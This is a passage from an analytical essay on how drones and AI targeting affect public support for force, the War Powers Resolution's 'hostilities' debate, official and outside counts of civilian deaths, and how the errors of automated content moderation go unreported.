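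The third experiment rules out only an extreme form of moral hazard, in which a safe weapon makes people stop caring whether they need to use it. People can prefer a good alternative to a drone strike and still resist the strike less than they would an invasion.

### Imagining a different war

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, later pointed out a problem with comparisons of this kind. Leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, and may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so someone who reads about a drone strike may imagine a different war from someone who reads about paratroopers.

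Suppose that the weapon has no effect on anyone's opinion, and that 60 percent of people would attack a dangerous enemy but only 50 percent a weak one. If everyone who reads about drones imagines the dangerous enemy and everyone who reads about paratroopers imagines the weak one, drones will appear to add 10 points of support. Random assignment does not solve this, because it makes the two groups of readers alike but does not make them imagine the same enemy. Methodologists call the missing condition information equivalence, which means that the groups differ only in their beliefs about the thing under study.

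In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. The weather is unrelated to how dangerous the enemy is or how much the mission matters, so participants had no reason to imagine a different war in each case. Support for using drones and support for using ground troops no longer differed.

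This seriously weakens the second premise, especially since one of the researchers had coauthored the original result. It does not prove that the effect is always zero. The weather story implies that the government was willing to send soldiers, which may persuade some readers that the mission is worth the risk. It also leaves out the case that most worries critics, in which a leader who would never have sent soldiers sends drones instead. The dissertation *Prone to Drone* reports further experiments that varied the amount and type of risk, and found that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported force more as a result. The safest reading is that drones raise public support a little in some circumstances, and that the early experiments probably overstated the effect.

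### When civilian deaths count for more

Drones might also make the public less tolerant of civilian deaths. They can watch a target for hours and strike with small missiles, so people may come to expect that only the intended target will die. *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh, 2015) reports two survey experiments that tested this idea. In the first, the possibility of civilian casualties reduced support for an attack more than the possibility of military casualties or failure did. In the second, all respondents read about the same outcomes, but those who had read about precision weapons were less tolerant of civilian harm than those who had read about other weapons.

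Civilian deaths could therefore partly replace soldiers' deaths as a harm signal. They would be a better signal in one respect, since they measure harm to the people a drone campaign endangers. Something like this happened under President Obama, when public anger over American strikes in Pakistan encouraged him to require near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians (*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, 2022).

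Foreign civilians' deaths are a much less reliable signal than soldiers' deaths. An army knows when one of its soldiers has died, and so does the soldier's family, who can vote and speak to reporters. The families of foreign civilians seldom have that influence, and citizens of the country that launched the missile may never hear of the deaths. Walsh told his respondents the outcome, so his results show how people react to civilian harm when they know about it, but not how often they find out. According to Walsh and Schulzke, some commentators expect drones instead to make people at home stop paying attention to a war, including to the suffering of foreign civilians.

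### Italy, Poland and Germany

Nearly all the early experiments used American respondents, whose views may partly reflect Vietnam and the September 11 attacks. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, adapted the Yemen story for 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. They ran the surveys in 2022, including two in Italy. In their version, the terrorists had tried to attack the respondent's country, which planned to retaliate with either paratroopers or drones. Some respondents who read about drones also read a reminder that no military personnel would be at risk. Respondents rated the plan and estimated the likelihood of military deaths, both on seven-point scales.

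| Planned attack | Average support | Expected likelihood of military deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no soldiers are at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

Drones increased support by 0.23 points, or 0.11 standard deviations, which Alparone and colleagues describe as small and potentially negligible. In Germany, there was no significant difference. The reminder made people expect even fewer deaths among their own soldiers but did not significantly increase their support (last two rows). Fear of casualties may influence support less in Europe than in the United States, or people may stop responding once the danger to soldiers seems low enough.

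Telling other respondents that drone strikes had often killed civilians reduced support by 0.27 standard deviations, more than twice the increase from using drones. Alparone and colleagues also describe the fall as more than one point on the scale, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. A warning that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists reduced support by 0.23 standard deviations. The paratrooper group received no warning about civilians, so these results do not show that Europeans would prefer a ground attack if they knew the risks of both. They do fit Walsh's finding that civilian harm matters a lot to people who hear about it.

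This experiment had the problem that McDonald and Walsh identified, because the story didn't explain why the government had chosen its weapon. The true effect of drones in these countries could be smaller than 0.11 standard deviations.

### From remote control to AI

All of these experiments concern drones that a person flies remotely. They test the effect of taking soldiers off the battlefield, which can happen without AI. If an AI system also selects the target or decides when to fire, there may be no person who clearly made that decision.

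In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how control was divided between the human and the machine. Participants' trust in the system's reliability hardly changed. But when a mistake killed civilians, they blamed the drone operator less if the machine had more autonomy.

Blaming the operator less is reasonable if the operator really had less control. It matters for the harm signal because blame is one way that knowing about a death leads to pressure on someone to prevent the next one. If people blame a commander or a minister instead, that pressure may fall on someone better able to prevent deaths, but if they treat the death as a technical fault, the pressure may disappear. We can't tell which of these happens just from a drop in blame for the operator.

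Support for autonomous weapons also depends on how people expect them to perform. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, summarized in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The special willingness to fight terrorists that Walsh and Schulzke found among Americans may not extend to these weapons.

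*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest survey, but it is also the least direct test. In January 2026, the survey asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 out of 7.

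People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use. Support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on the scale of perceived benefits, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness (readiness to use military force). Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted less support for the fully autonomous weapon but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a powerful technology before its rivals do.

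This survey cannot show whether AI makes the public more willing to fight, because it measures approval of a technology, not willingness to start a war, and never compares AI with sending soldiers. To test this, researchers would need to keep the war and the risk to soldiers constant and change only whether a human or an AI system controlled the weapon.

### The duty to spare soldiers

Armies may still be right to use drones even if drones weaken a restraint on war. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armed forces must protect their own personnel as far as they can. On his view, a commander needs a good reason to order someone into deadly danger and doesn't have one if a drone could do the job just as well, so refusing to use the drone would be wrong.

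If the danger to soldiers serves to make voters think carefully about war, as a critic might argue, then soldiers are dying partly to keep other people attentive. Body armor also reduces casualties and presumably makes wars easier to support, but nobody would take it away for that reason.

Strawser's argument is convincing about how to carry out an attack that a country has good reason to make, but it helps much less in deciding whether to attack. Drones protect soldiers whom a government would otherwise have sent. When the government would otherwise have stayed out, no soldiers would have been in danger, so the duty to protect them cannot justify the strike. The moral hazard argument is about these latter cases, so Strawser and the critics can both be right.

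Defenders of drones also argue that drones kill fewer civilians. Walsh and Schulzke report that critics blame drones for as many as 800 civilian casualties in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, with some estimates much higher. The US military counted about 66,000 civilian deaths in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. This comparison is too favorable to drones, because the Iraqi figure covers an entire war and includes people killed by insurgents and militias. A fairer comparison would be between a drone strike and a raid or piloted air strike on the same target. Extra uses of force are also not always bad, since the public support that drones add could as easily help a government stop a massacre as start an unnecessary war.

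The public does not seem to judge drone strikes by soldiers' safety alone. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 experiment on about six hundred Americans, according to the Modern War Institute's count. The experiment varied why a fictional country used drones and whether other countries also controlled the strikes. Respondents combined concern for soldiers with concern for civilians, and saw strikes as more legitimate when the country appeared to accept outside control. This could be a useful restraint, but for strikes in support of troops on a declared battlefield, outside control could also mislead people into excusing the country for civilian casualties altogether.

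### Have governments used more force?

Surveys cannot establish whether drones have led to more war. Walsh and Schulzke count hundreds of U.S. drone strikes on suspected terrorists in at least seven countries between 2001 and 2016. In 1998, before it had armed drones, the United States fired cruise missiles at al Qaeda bases in Sudan and Afghanistan after attacks on two of its embassies, but did not continue the campaign. The drone strikes in Pakistan continued and expanded under Obama, even though Pakistan had withdrawn its consent.

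However, armed drones arrived at almost the same time as the September 11 attacks, which would have led to more American military action even without drones. The number of drone strikes was also bound to rise from zero once armed drones existed. To show that drones increased the use of force overall, researchers would also have to count ground raids, piloted air strikes and missile attacks, and work out how many of these drones replaced.

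Other countries could provide a better test. The United States, Israel and the United Kingdom were the first to have armed drones. By 2016, 15 more countries had acquired them and more than half of those had carried out strikes, according to figures cited by Alparone and colleagues. Brookings' *What makes a drone strike legitimate in the eyes of the public* reports that France conducted dozens of strikes in Africa, mainly in Mali, within months of December 2021. But it also reports that watchdog groups have concentrated on American strikes and that few databases cover other countries' strikes.

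AI could increase the use of force even if public opinion doesn't change. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped select targets for the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, which let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. If those reports are right, AI increased the number of attacks in a war that leaders had already decided to fight.

The most useful study would measure how much force countries used before and after acquiring armed drones, and compare them with similar countries that never did. It would still face a difficulty like the one McDonald and Walsh found in the survey experiments. Governments may buy drones because they already expect to fight, and researchers could then learn little from their later wars about what the drones had changed.

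## Legal limits and official counts when no soldiers are at risk

Danger to soldiers can matter in law as well as in public opinion. The main US statute limiting a president's power to fight without Congress's approval applies when American forces are in "hostilities". If "hostilities" means that someone must be shooting at American forces, the statute sets no time limit on attacks from a safe distance, however many people they kill.

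### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto, near the end of the Vietnam War. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, an essay by a former State Department official, explains how it works. A president who sends forces into actual or clearly imminent hostilities without authorization from Congress must report this within 48 hours. The report starts a 60-day clock, after which the president must end the operation unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorized it. Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits* mentions a possible 30-day extension. Sending combat-equipped troops to a country where they are not fighting also requires a report, but that report does not start the clock.

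Congress did not define "hostilities". A House committee report on the bill explained that the drafters had preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader, and that it included "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear danger of fighting. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower definition, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". A missile strike on people who cannot shoot back might not meet that definition, because an exchange of fire needs two sides.

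### From Libya to the boat strikes

The difference became important in 2011, when American forces were still part of NATO's air campaign in Libya after 60 days. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, thought the 60-day limit applied, but President Obama decided it did not. His administration argued that the mission was limited and supported NATO and a UN resolution, that American forces faced little danger, that the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and that the United States was using limited means, including Predator drone strikes. The absence of ground troops supported the claims about danger and escalation.

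The Trump administration later relied on the danger to American forces alone. On September 2, 2025, it began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, that it said were smuggling drugs. The White House reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the 60 days would end on November 3. *Trump administration says War Powers Resolution does not apply to boat strikes* (Fouda, 2025) reports that shortly before then, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official said the weapons were fired "largely by unmanned aerial vehicles launched from naval vessels", too far away for the boats' crews to hurt any Americans. The official told reporters that even on its broadest reading, the Resolution applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way".

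On this argument, the number of strikes and deaths and the length of the campaign are irrelevant. By November 2, the United States had killed 65 people in 15 strikes, by Just Security's count. By about September 20, 2026, it had killed at least 231 people in 69 strikes, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026), and another strike killed four people in early October. More than two thirds of the deaths came after the deadline. A broader reading of "hostilities" might not have prevented them, because a president can also ignore the limit. An analyst at the Project on Government Oversight told Roll Call that presidents have tended to act for 60 days and then dare Congress to stop them.

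### The legal reply

Critics first cite the statute's history. Congress passed the Resolution partly because of Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, and Clement Zablocki, one of its main architects, said that the executive's insistence on continuing the bombing had helped the bill. The same Congress is unlikely to have meant to exempt air strikes. Drones differ in that the crews over Cambodia could be shot down, but the committee's definition of hostilities did not require any shots to be fired.

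They also point to what presidents have told Congress. Administrations of both parties have reported strikes as hostilities when American forces were in little danger:

| Operation | What the administration told Congress |
|---|---|
| Missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, 1998 | Hostilities |
| Air campaign in Libya, 2011 | Not hostilities |
| Strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen, 2016 | Hostilities |
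| Strikes on the Syrian government, 2017 and 2018 | Hostilities |
| Boat strikes, 2025 | Reported as hostilities in September, not hostilities by November |

The practice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the strikes reported as hostilities were all brief and ended before the 60-day clock started by the reports ran out. Presidents adopted the narrow definition only for the two campaigns in the table that lasted longer than 60 days.

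Congress has continued to use the broad definition of hostilities. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, cites a 2019 resolution that counted midair refueling of other countries' aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and a 2020 resolution that did the same for the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Congress passed both, and Trump vetoed them. The administration also told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the smugglers on the boats but not in hostilities, which is hard to reconcile with the War Powers Resolution, whose drafters chose "hostilities" as the broader term.

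The critics have the better account of what Congress meant, although the text gives the administration some support because its reference to introducing American forces into hostilities suggests a concern with where the troops are. The critics' difficulty is that presidents apply the definition to their own actions.

### Congress and the courts

The Resolution originally let Congress order a president to withdraw forces by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. In 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of this kind, and lawyers widely regard the provision as unconstitutional. The alternative is a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to stop a war he wants to continue. Lawsuits have not provided another check. When ten members of the House sued over Libya, a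 federal judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

The Senate rejected a joint resolution against the boat strikes in the fall of 2025, and Vice President JD Vance later broke a tie to defeat one on Venezuela. Congress went further over the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. In June, the Senate adopted a concurrent resolution, already passed by the House, that directed Trump to end the war. According to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), the vote was 50 to 48, and the White House said the measure had "no significance". Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, describes it as the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. This is true only of concurrent resolutions, since both chambers also passed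 a similar directive in the 2019 Yemen resolution, which Trump vetoed.

The war continued. On July 23 the House voted again to end it, with four Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*, 2026). The Senate rejected a separate measure the same day and another on September 24, by 49 votes to 50. *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the September vote did not cancel the June resolution, which still directs the president to stop but has no practical force.

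### Counting the dead from a distance

The law's other weakness is that it does not require anyone to count the people harmed. A separate statute requires the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) to tell Congress each year how many civilians its operations killed.

When a report of civilian harm arrives, staff check whether it gives a date, time and place, and look for an American operation that matches. If they find none, they may recommend going no further. Otherwise, a unit that took no direct part in it decides whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The staff can use surveillance video and intelligence that outsiders never see, but without troops on the ground they often cannot talk to survivors.

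The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 shows how the evidence behind official counts can differ between ground operations and air strikes. It attributes eight deaths to a 2018 ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, for which investigators had site visits and witness interviews. It attributes another 153 deaths to three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025: five in Sanaa, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 near Saada. (The report's text reverses the numbers of dead and injured for Saada, but only the figures in its table fit the total.) Because the area was contested, the units involved in the three strikes relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses.

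Much of the official count therefore starts with reports from outside the military. The command responsible for Yemen was still assessing 15 other incidents, all reported by nongovernmental organizations. In Africa, the military acted on six reports in 2025, two from civil society groups and four from open sources. Information from civil society groups also led it to acknowledge, seven years late, that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a teenage boy.

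The same report lists no civilian casualties from the boat strikes. It refers readers to the legal definitions of "civilians" and "combatants", and its method leaves out people who have lost civilian protection "by engaging in hostilities". The zero therefore seems to reflect a decision about who counts as a civilian, not a finding that the people aboard survived. The administration is not strictly contradicting itself, because "hostilities" has a different meaning in the law of war than it does for the 60-day limit. But the limit is not applied to the strikes, and the deaths are not included in the civilian count.

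### Two counts of the same war

Airwars, a monitoring group in London, collects public claims of harm from local news and social media and matches them to particular strikes. This can uncover incidents that no soldier reported, but it depends on witnesses being able to publish what they saw and on platforms not deleting it. It can also be hard to tell from a post whether a dead man was a fighter, or whose aircraft killed him. The Department of War says that such information, on its own, can be incomplete or inaccurate.

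The two methods can give very different totals. About three years into the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition acknowledged at least 800 civilian deaths, while Airwars put the number above 5,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US-Led Coalition Admits Killing at Least 800 Civilians by Airstrikes*.

Field workers from Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organization, visited several of the sites bombed during the Yemen campaign of March 15 to May 6, 2025. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, published the resulting count of 208 civilians killed and 341 injured.

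| Campaign | Official deaths | Outside count | Official as a share of outside count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 to about late 2017 | at least 800 | more than 5,000 (Airwars) | about 16% |
| Yemen, March to May 2025 | 153 | 208 (Mwatana) | 74% |

The gap of 55 deaths in Yemen may shrink as the Pentagon finishes its 15 open cases. Some of the gap may also come from disagreements about the three strikes the Pentagon has already counted, or about who was a civilian. The higher figure may be incomplete too, since Mwatana did not reach every site. By both counts, the campaign was exceptionally deadly. Airwars found that it killed almost as many Yemeni civilians in 52 days as American strikes had in the previous 23 years, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*.

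### The offices that did the counting

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. By February 2025 it had hired staff, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and begun building a shared database of incidents. That month, senior officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the program. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision as of April 2026, but the Army had already stopped funding the database, the steering committee had stopped meeting and many of the staff had left. The Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with a civilian harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to write a compliance plan.

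Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the program's staff shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from 16 of these staff to one, after saying it needed at least nine. It had warned in early 2025 that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Commanders saw the staff as useful for hitting the right target as well as for counting mistakes afterward.

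*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the assessments. Software could help a small staff sort through reports, but it cannot make up for missing witness interviews.

Civilian deaths did eventually produce some pressure. After strikes in Yemen and Iran drew criticism abroad and questions from Congress, the policy chief proposed in April 2026 to restart the program with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. In late August the Pentagon was still only exploring a partial restoration, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In September a multinational group that the United States had helped to found met to discuss protecting civilians, but the United States sent no delegation, according to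 Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

### The school in Minab

The worst known incident of the Iran war was a strike on a primary school in the southern town of Minab on the first day. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, including 120 children. The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Reed's office, cites credible reports of at least 175 deaths.

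News organizations attribute the strike to the United States, and officials involved in an internal Pentagon review have told reporters the same. The government has not formally accepted responsibility or released the review, so this account of the causes relies on those officials. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, gives the most detail. American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

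Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven, an AI battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If the officials are right, the staff had stopped looking for such flaws themselves.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, and its headline goes further than its contents. The officials named old intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI, which is different from saying that AI chose the school. Reports that AI helped select targets across the wider campaign do not show what it did in this case. Central Command's earlier warning also does not prove that a full civilian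 protection staff would have spotted the school, though finding out who lives and works near a target was part of their job.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the software can search the records where analysts leave notes like the one from 2019. Central Command could test the new checks by planting errors and seeing whether the checks catch them with and without a human analyst.

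## Automated content moderation and the errors nobody reports

Airwars counts civilian deaths partly from what witnesses post on social media, and software often decides whether those posts stay online. The software can remove a post that breaks no rule, or leave up one that does. Platforms used to rely mostly on users to flag bad posts and on moderators to check them before removal. Now they remove many posts before anyone has seen them. This spares users and moderators much distress, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake.

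### From upload to appeal

On a large platform, a classifier (a program trained on earlier decisions) estimates how likely a post is to break the rules. The platform then removes the post, demotes it by showing it to fewer people, sends it to a human reviewer or leaves it alone. If the platform acts, it should notify the person who posted it, who can appeal. A reviewer then looks at the post again and upholds or reverses the decision. Each step produces a signal that leaves out some errors.

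| Step | Signal | Errors missing from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier scores a post | Number of posts flagged | Harmful posts with low scores |
| The platform removes or demotes the post | Number of actions | The count does not separate right actions from wrong ones |
| The platform notifies the poster | The poster knows about the decision | Demotions that the platform does not mention |
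| The poster appeals | Number of appeals | Mistakes that the poster ignores or cannot appeal |
| A reviewer decides the appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

Human review before removal provides another signal of classifier errors. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, and their corrections make the classifier more accurate. The uploaders never learn that their videos were flagged. Without that review, the classifier's mistakes become wrongful removals that uploaders have to discover and contest themselves.

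### What the proactive detection rate leaves out

Platforms often cite their proactive detection rate, the share of the content they acted on that they found before any user reported it:

proactive rate = found first by the platform ÷ (found first by the platform + reported first by users)

This formula leaves out harmful posts that nobody found. Suppose users publish 1,000 harmful posts. The software finds 400, users report another 100, and the platform removes all 500, so the rate is 80 percent. The next year, the software finds 475 out of 1,000 and users report 25. The rate rises to 95 percent and user reports fall by three quarters, but 500 harmful posts stay online, the same number as the year before. The rate would also be 95 percent if the software had found 950 posts and users had reported the other 50, leaving none online.

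A high rate means that users started only a small share of the removals, but the rate can rise without any fall in user reports. If software removes a threat before its target reads it, the target has nothing to report, and most people would call that a success. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020) put its rate for hate speech at 88.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and 94.5 percent in the second. Meanwhile, the number of posts it acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, so the number that users had reported first grew from about 1.08 million to 1.24 million.

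To count the rule-breaking posts that a moderation system misses, a platform has to estimate the system's recall, the share of all such posts that it catches. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish figures like these. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles them for the second half of 2025.

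| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

By these figures, Facebook's system is usually right when it flags a post but misses nearly half of the violations. Of every 100 posts it flags, 96 break the rules. If those 96 are 52 percent of all violations, there are about 185 violations, and the system misses 89 of them. Users or reviewers may catch some of the 89. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system classifies correctly, still rounds to 100 percent because nearly all posts are harmless and the system leaves them alone.

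YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have defined the measure differently from the other platforms. Each platform calculated its own figures, and its estimate of recall is only as accurate as its check of the posts its software didn't flag.

### Facebook without its reviewers

In March 2020, Facebook sent its content reviewers home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and relied more on automation. This amounted to a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't plan but can learn from. Rosen (2020), the company's vice president of integrity, described the results in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*.

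Facebook acted on 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, which it owned, the number fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. Rosen attributed the decline to having fewer reviewers, not to a fall in harmful material. Facebook's proactive rate for this category stayed at about 98 percent, so anyone who followed only that rate would have missed the change. The shortage of reviewers may not explain the whole decline, though. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) notes that Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, so the number was already falling steeply before most of the disruption.

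Appeals fell much further. Facebook's charts give these figures:

| Category | Appeals, January–March | Appeals, April–June | Items acted on, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.3 million | 12,600 | 35.7 million |
| Violent and graphic content | 481,300 | 670 | 15.1 million |
| Terrorism | 180,100 | 330 | 8.7 million |
| Organized hate | 232,900 | 640 | 4 million |
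| Hate speech | 1.3 million | 30,000 | 22.5 million |
| Bullying and harassment | 552,700 | 570 | 2.4 million |
| Drugs | 122,400 | 28,800 | 5.8 million |
| Firearms | 109,200 | 41,000 | 1.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury | 21,400 | 10 | 911,000 |
| Spam | 2.2 million | 95,900 | 1.4 billion |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 56,000 | 40 | 9.5 million |

The total dropped 97 percent, from about 7.6 million to 211,000. The drop doesn't show whether users had become happier with Facebook's decisions, because Facebook often did not offer them an appeal. Users could still tell the company that they disagreed, and Rosen writes that staff reviewed many of these objections and restored posts where appropriate.

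The terrorism category gives an idea of how many errors the appeals missed. Users filed 330 appeals in the second quarter, but Facebook restored 533,000 posts without an appeal, according to Gizmodo. Some of these restorations may have followed users' informal objections, and Facebook may have removed some of the posts in earlier quarters. Appeals had been a poor guide to errors in this category even when they were widely available. In the first quarter, Facebook restored 22,900 terrorism posts after an appeal, about one in ten of all those it restored, and 199,200 without one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, a 2020 report on the removal of war crimes evidence.

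Facebook also failed to produce prevalence estimates for two categories, violent and graphic content and adult nudity. Rosen said the company had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring some of its efforts. That is a defensible choice in an emergency, but it meant Facebook lost the independent check on these two categories in the same months that it lost the appeals.

### YouTube's known and unknown errors

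YouTube had the same shortage of reviewers and openly chose to remove too much. It let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them broke no rule. Limiting removals to what its remaining staff could check would have left more harmful videos online. Removals more than doubled from the first quarter of 2020 to the second. They more than tripled for suspected violent extremism and for content that might harm children, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

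Unlike Facebook, YouTube kept its appeals open and assigned extra resources to them. Uploaders appealed against fewer than 3 percent of removals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25 percent to 50 percent. The known errors, as a share of all removals, were therefore below

0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015

or fewer than 15 in every 1,000. Uploaders did not contest the other 970 or more. If all of those removals were correct, the true error rate was under 1.5 percent. If they were wrong as often as the ones that uploaders contested, it was 50 percent. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a figure below 50 percent, but the appeals cannot narrow the range any further.

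Appeals roughly doubled, in line with removals, so about the same share of uploaders appealed as before, even though many more of the removals seem to have been wrong. One possible reason is that YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an uploader's channel) for videos that no human had reviewed. This was fair to the uploaders, but it also removed a penalty that would have led some of them to appeal.

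Neither company's figures isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because the pandemic also changed what people posted and Facebook was extending its hate speech detection to more languages at the time. The success rate of appeals to YouTube is still fairly strong evidence that its removals became less accurate, because YouTube said in advance that they would.

### Errors that the victim cannot see

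People can usually tell when a platform removes their post. If the platform demotes the post instead, the author sees only that few people responded, which can also happen because a post is uninteresting. Users call undisclosed demotion shadow banning. People in the EU have a right to challenge it, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), but first they have to suspect that it has happened. The record of such disputes is also very short. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, began accepting disputes about demotion only in March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

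Other removals hide harms that happened offline. Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos it had cited since 2007 to support allegations of abuse, and found that 619 of them, or 11 percent, were gone. In May 2020, it asked Facebook, Twitter and Google for access to the missing material so that it could archive it, but did not get access. A European police officer who investigates war crimes told Human Rights Watch that losing possible evidence had become a daily part of the job.

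The platforms may have been right to remove much of this. Perpetrators of abuses also post videos, and a film of an execution can be both propaganda that nobody should spread and evidence that a prosecutor needs. But removal usually also puts the evidence out of reach. Although national police can often obtain it with a warrant, international investigators have much weaker powers to do so, and journalists have none.

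The 11 percent covers only material that somebody had already found and judged important. No one outside the companies can do the same calculation for videos that software removes before anyone watches them. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020, according to Human Rights Watch. Automated systems flagged 93 percent of them, and YouTube removed about half of those before any user had seen them. Most had nothing to do with war, but YouTube classed almost 16 percent of the total, about 950,000 videos, as violent or graphic or as promoting violence and extremism, the categories in which a war crimes investigator would look.

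Platforms can also stop a video from appearing at all. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of material they considered terrorist content. By July 2020 it held more than 300,000 hashes, which members could use to block matching uploads. Outsiders could not inspect the material behind the hashes. If one company adds a witness's video by mistake, other platforms may block it too. A monitoring group would then find fewer reports of civilian deaths and could not easily tell whether fewer civilians had died or videos had been blocked.

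Human Rights Watch proposed an independent archive, drawing on the US system for images of child sexual abuse. US companies must preserve such material for a year, up from 90 days before the law changed in 2024. They must also send a copy to a nonprofit center, which alerts the police and may store the copy indefinitely. An EU regulation adopted in 2021 requires platforms to keep terrorist content for six months after removing it. That helps the police with recent cases but does much less for war crimes, because investigations sometimes begin years after the events.

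### Meta's shift to language models

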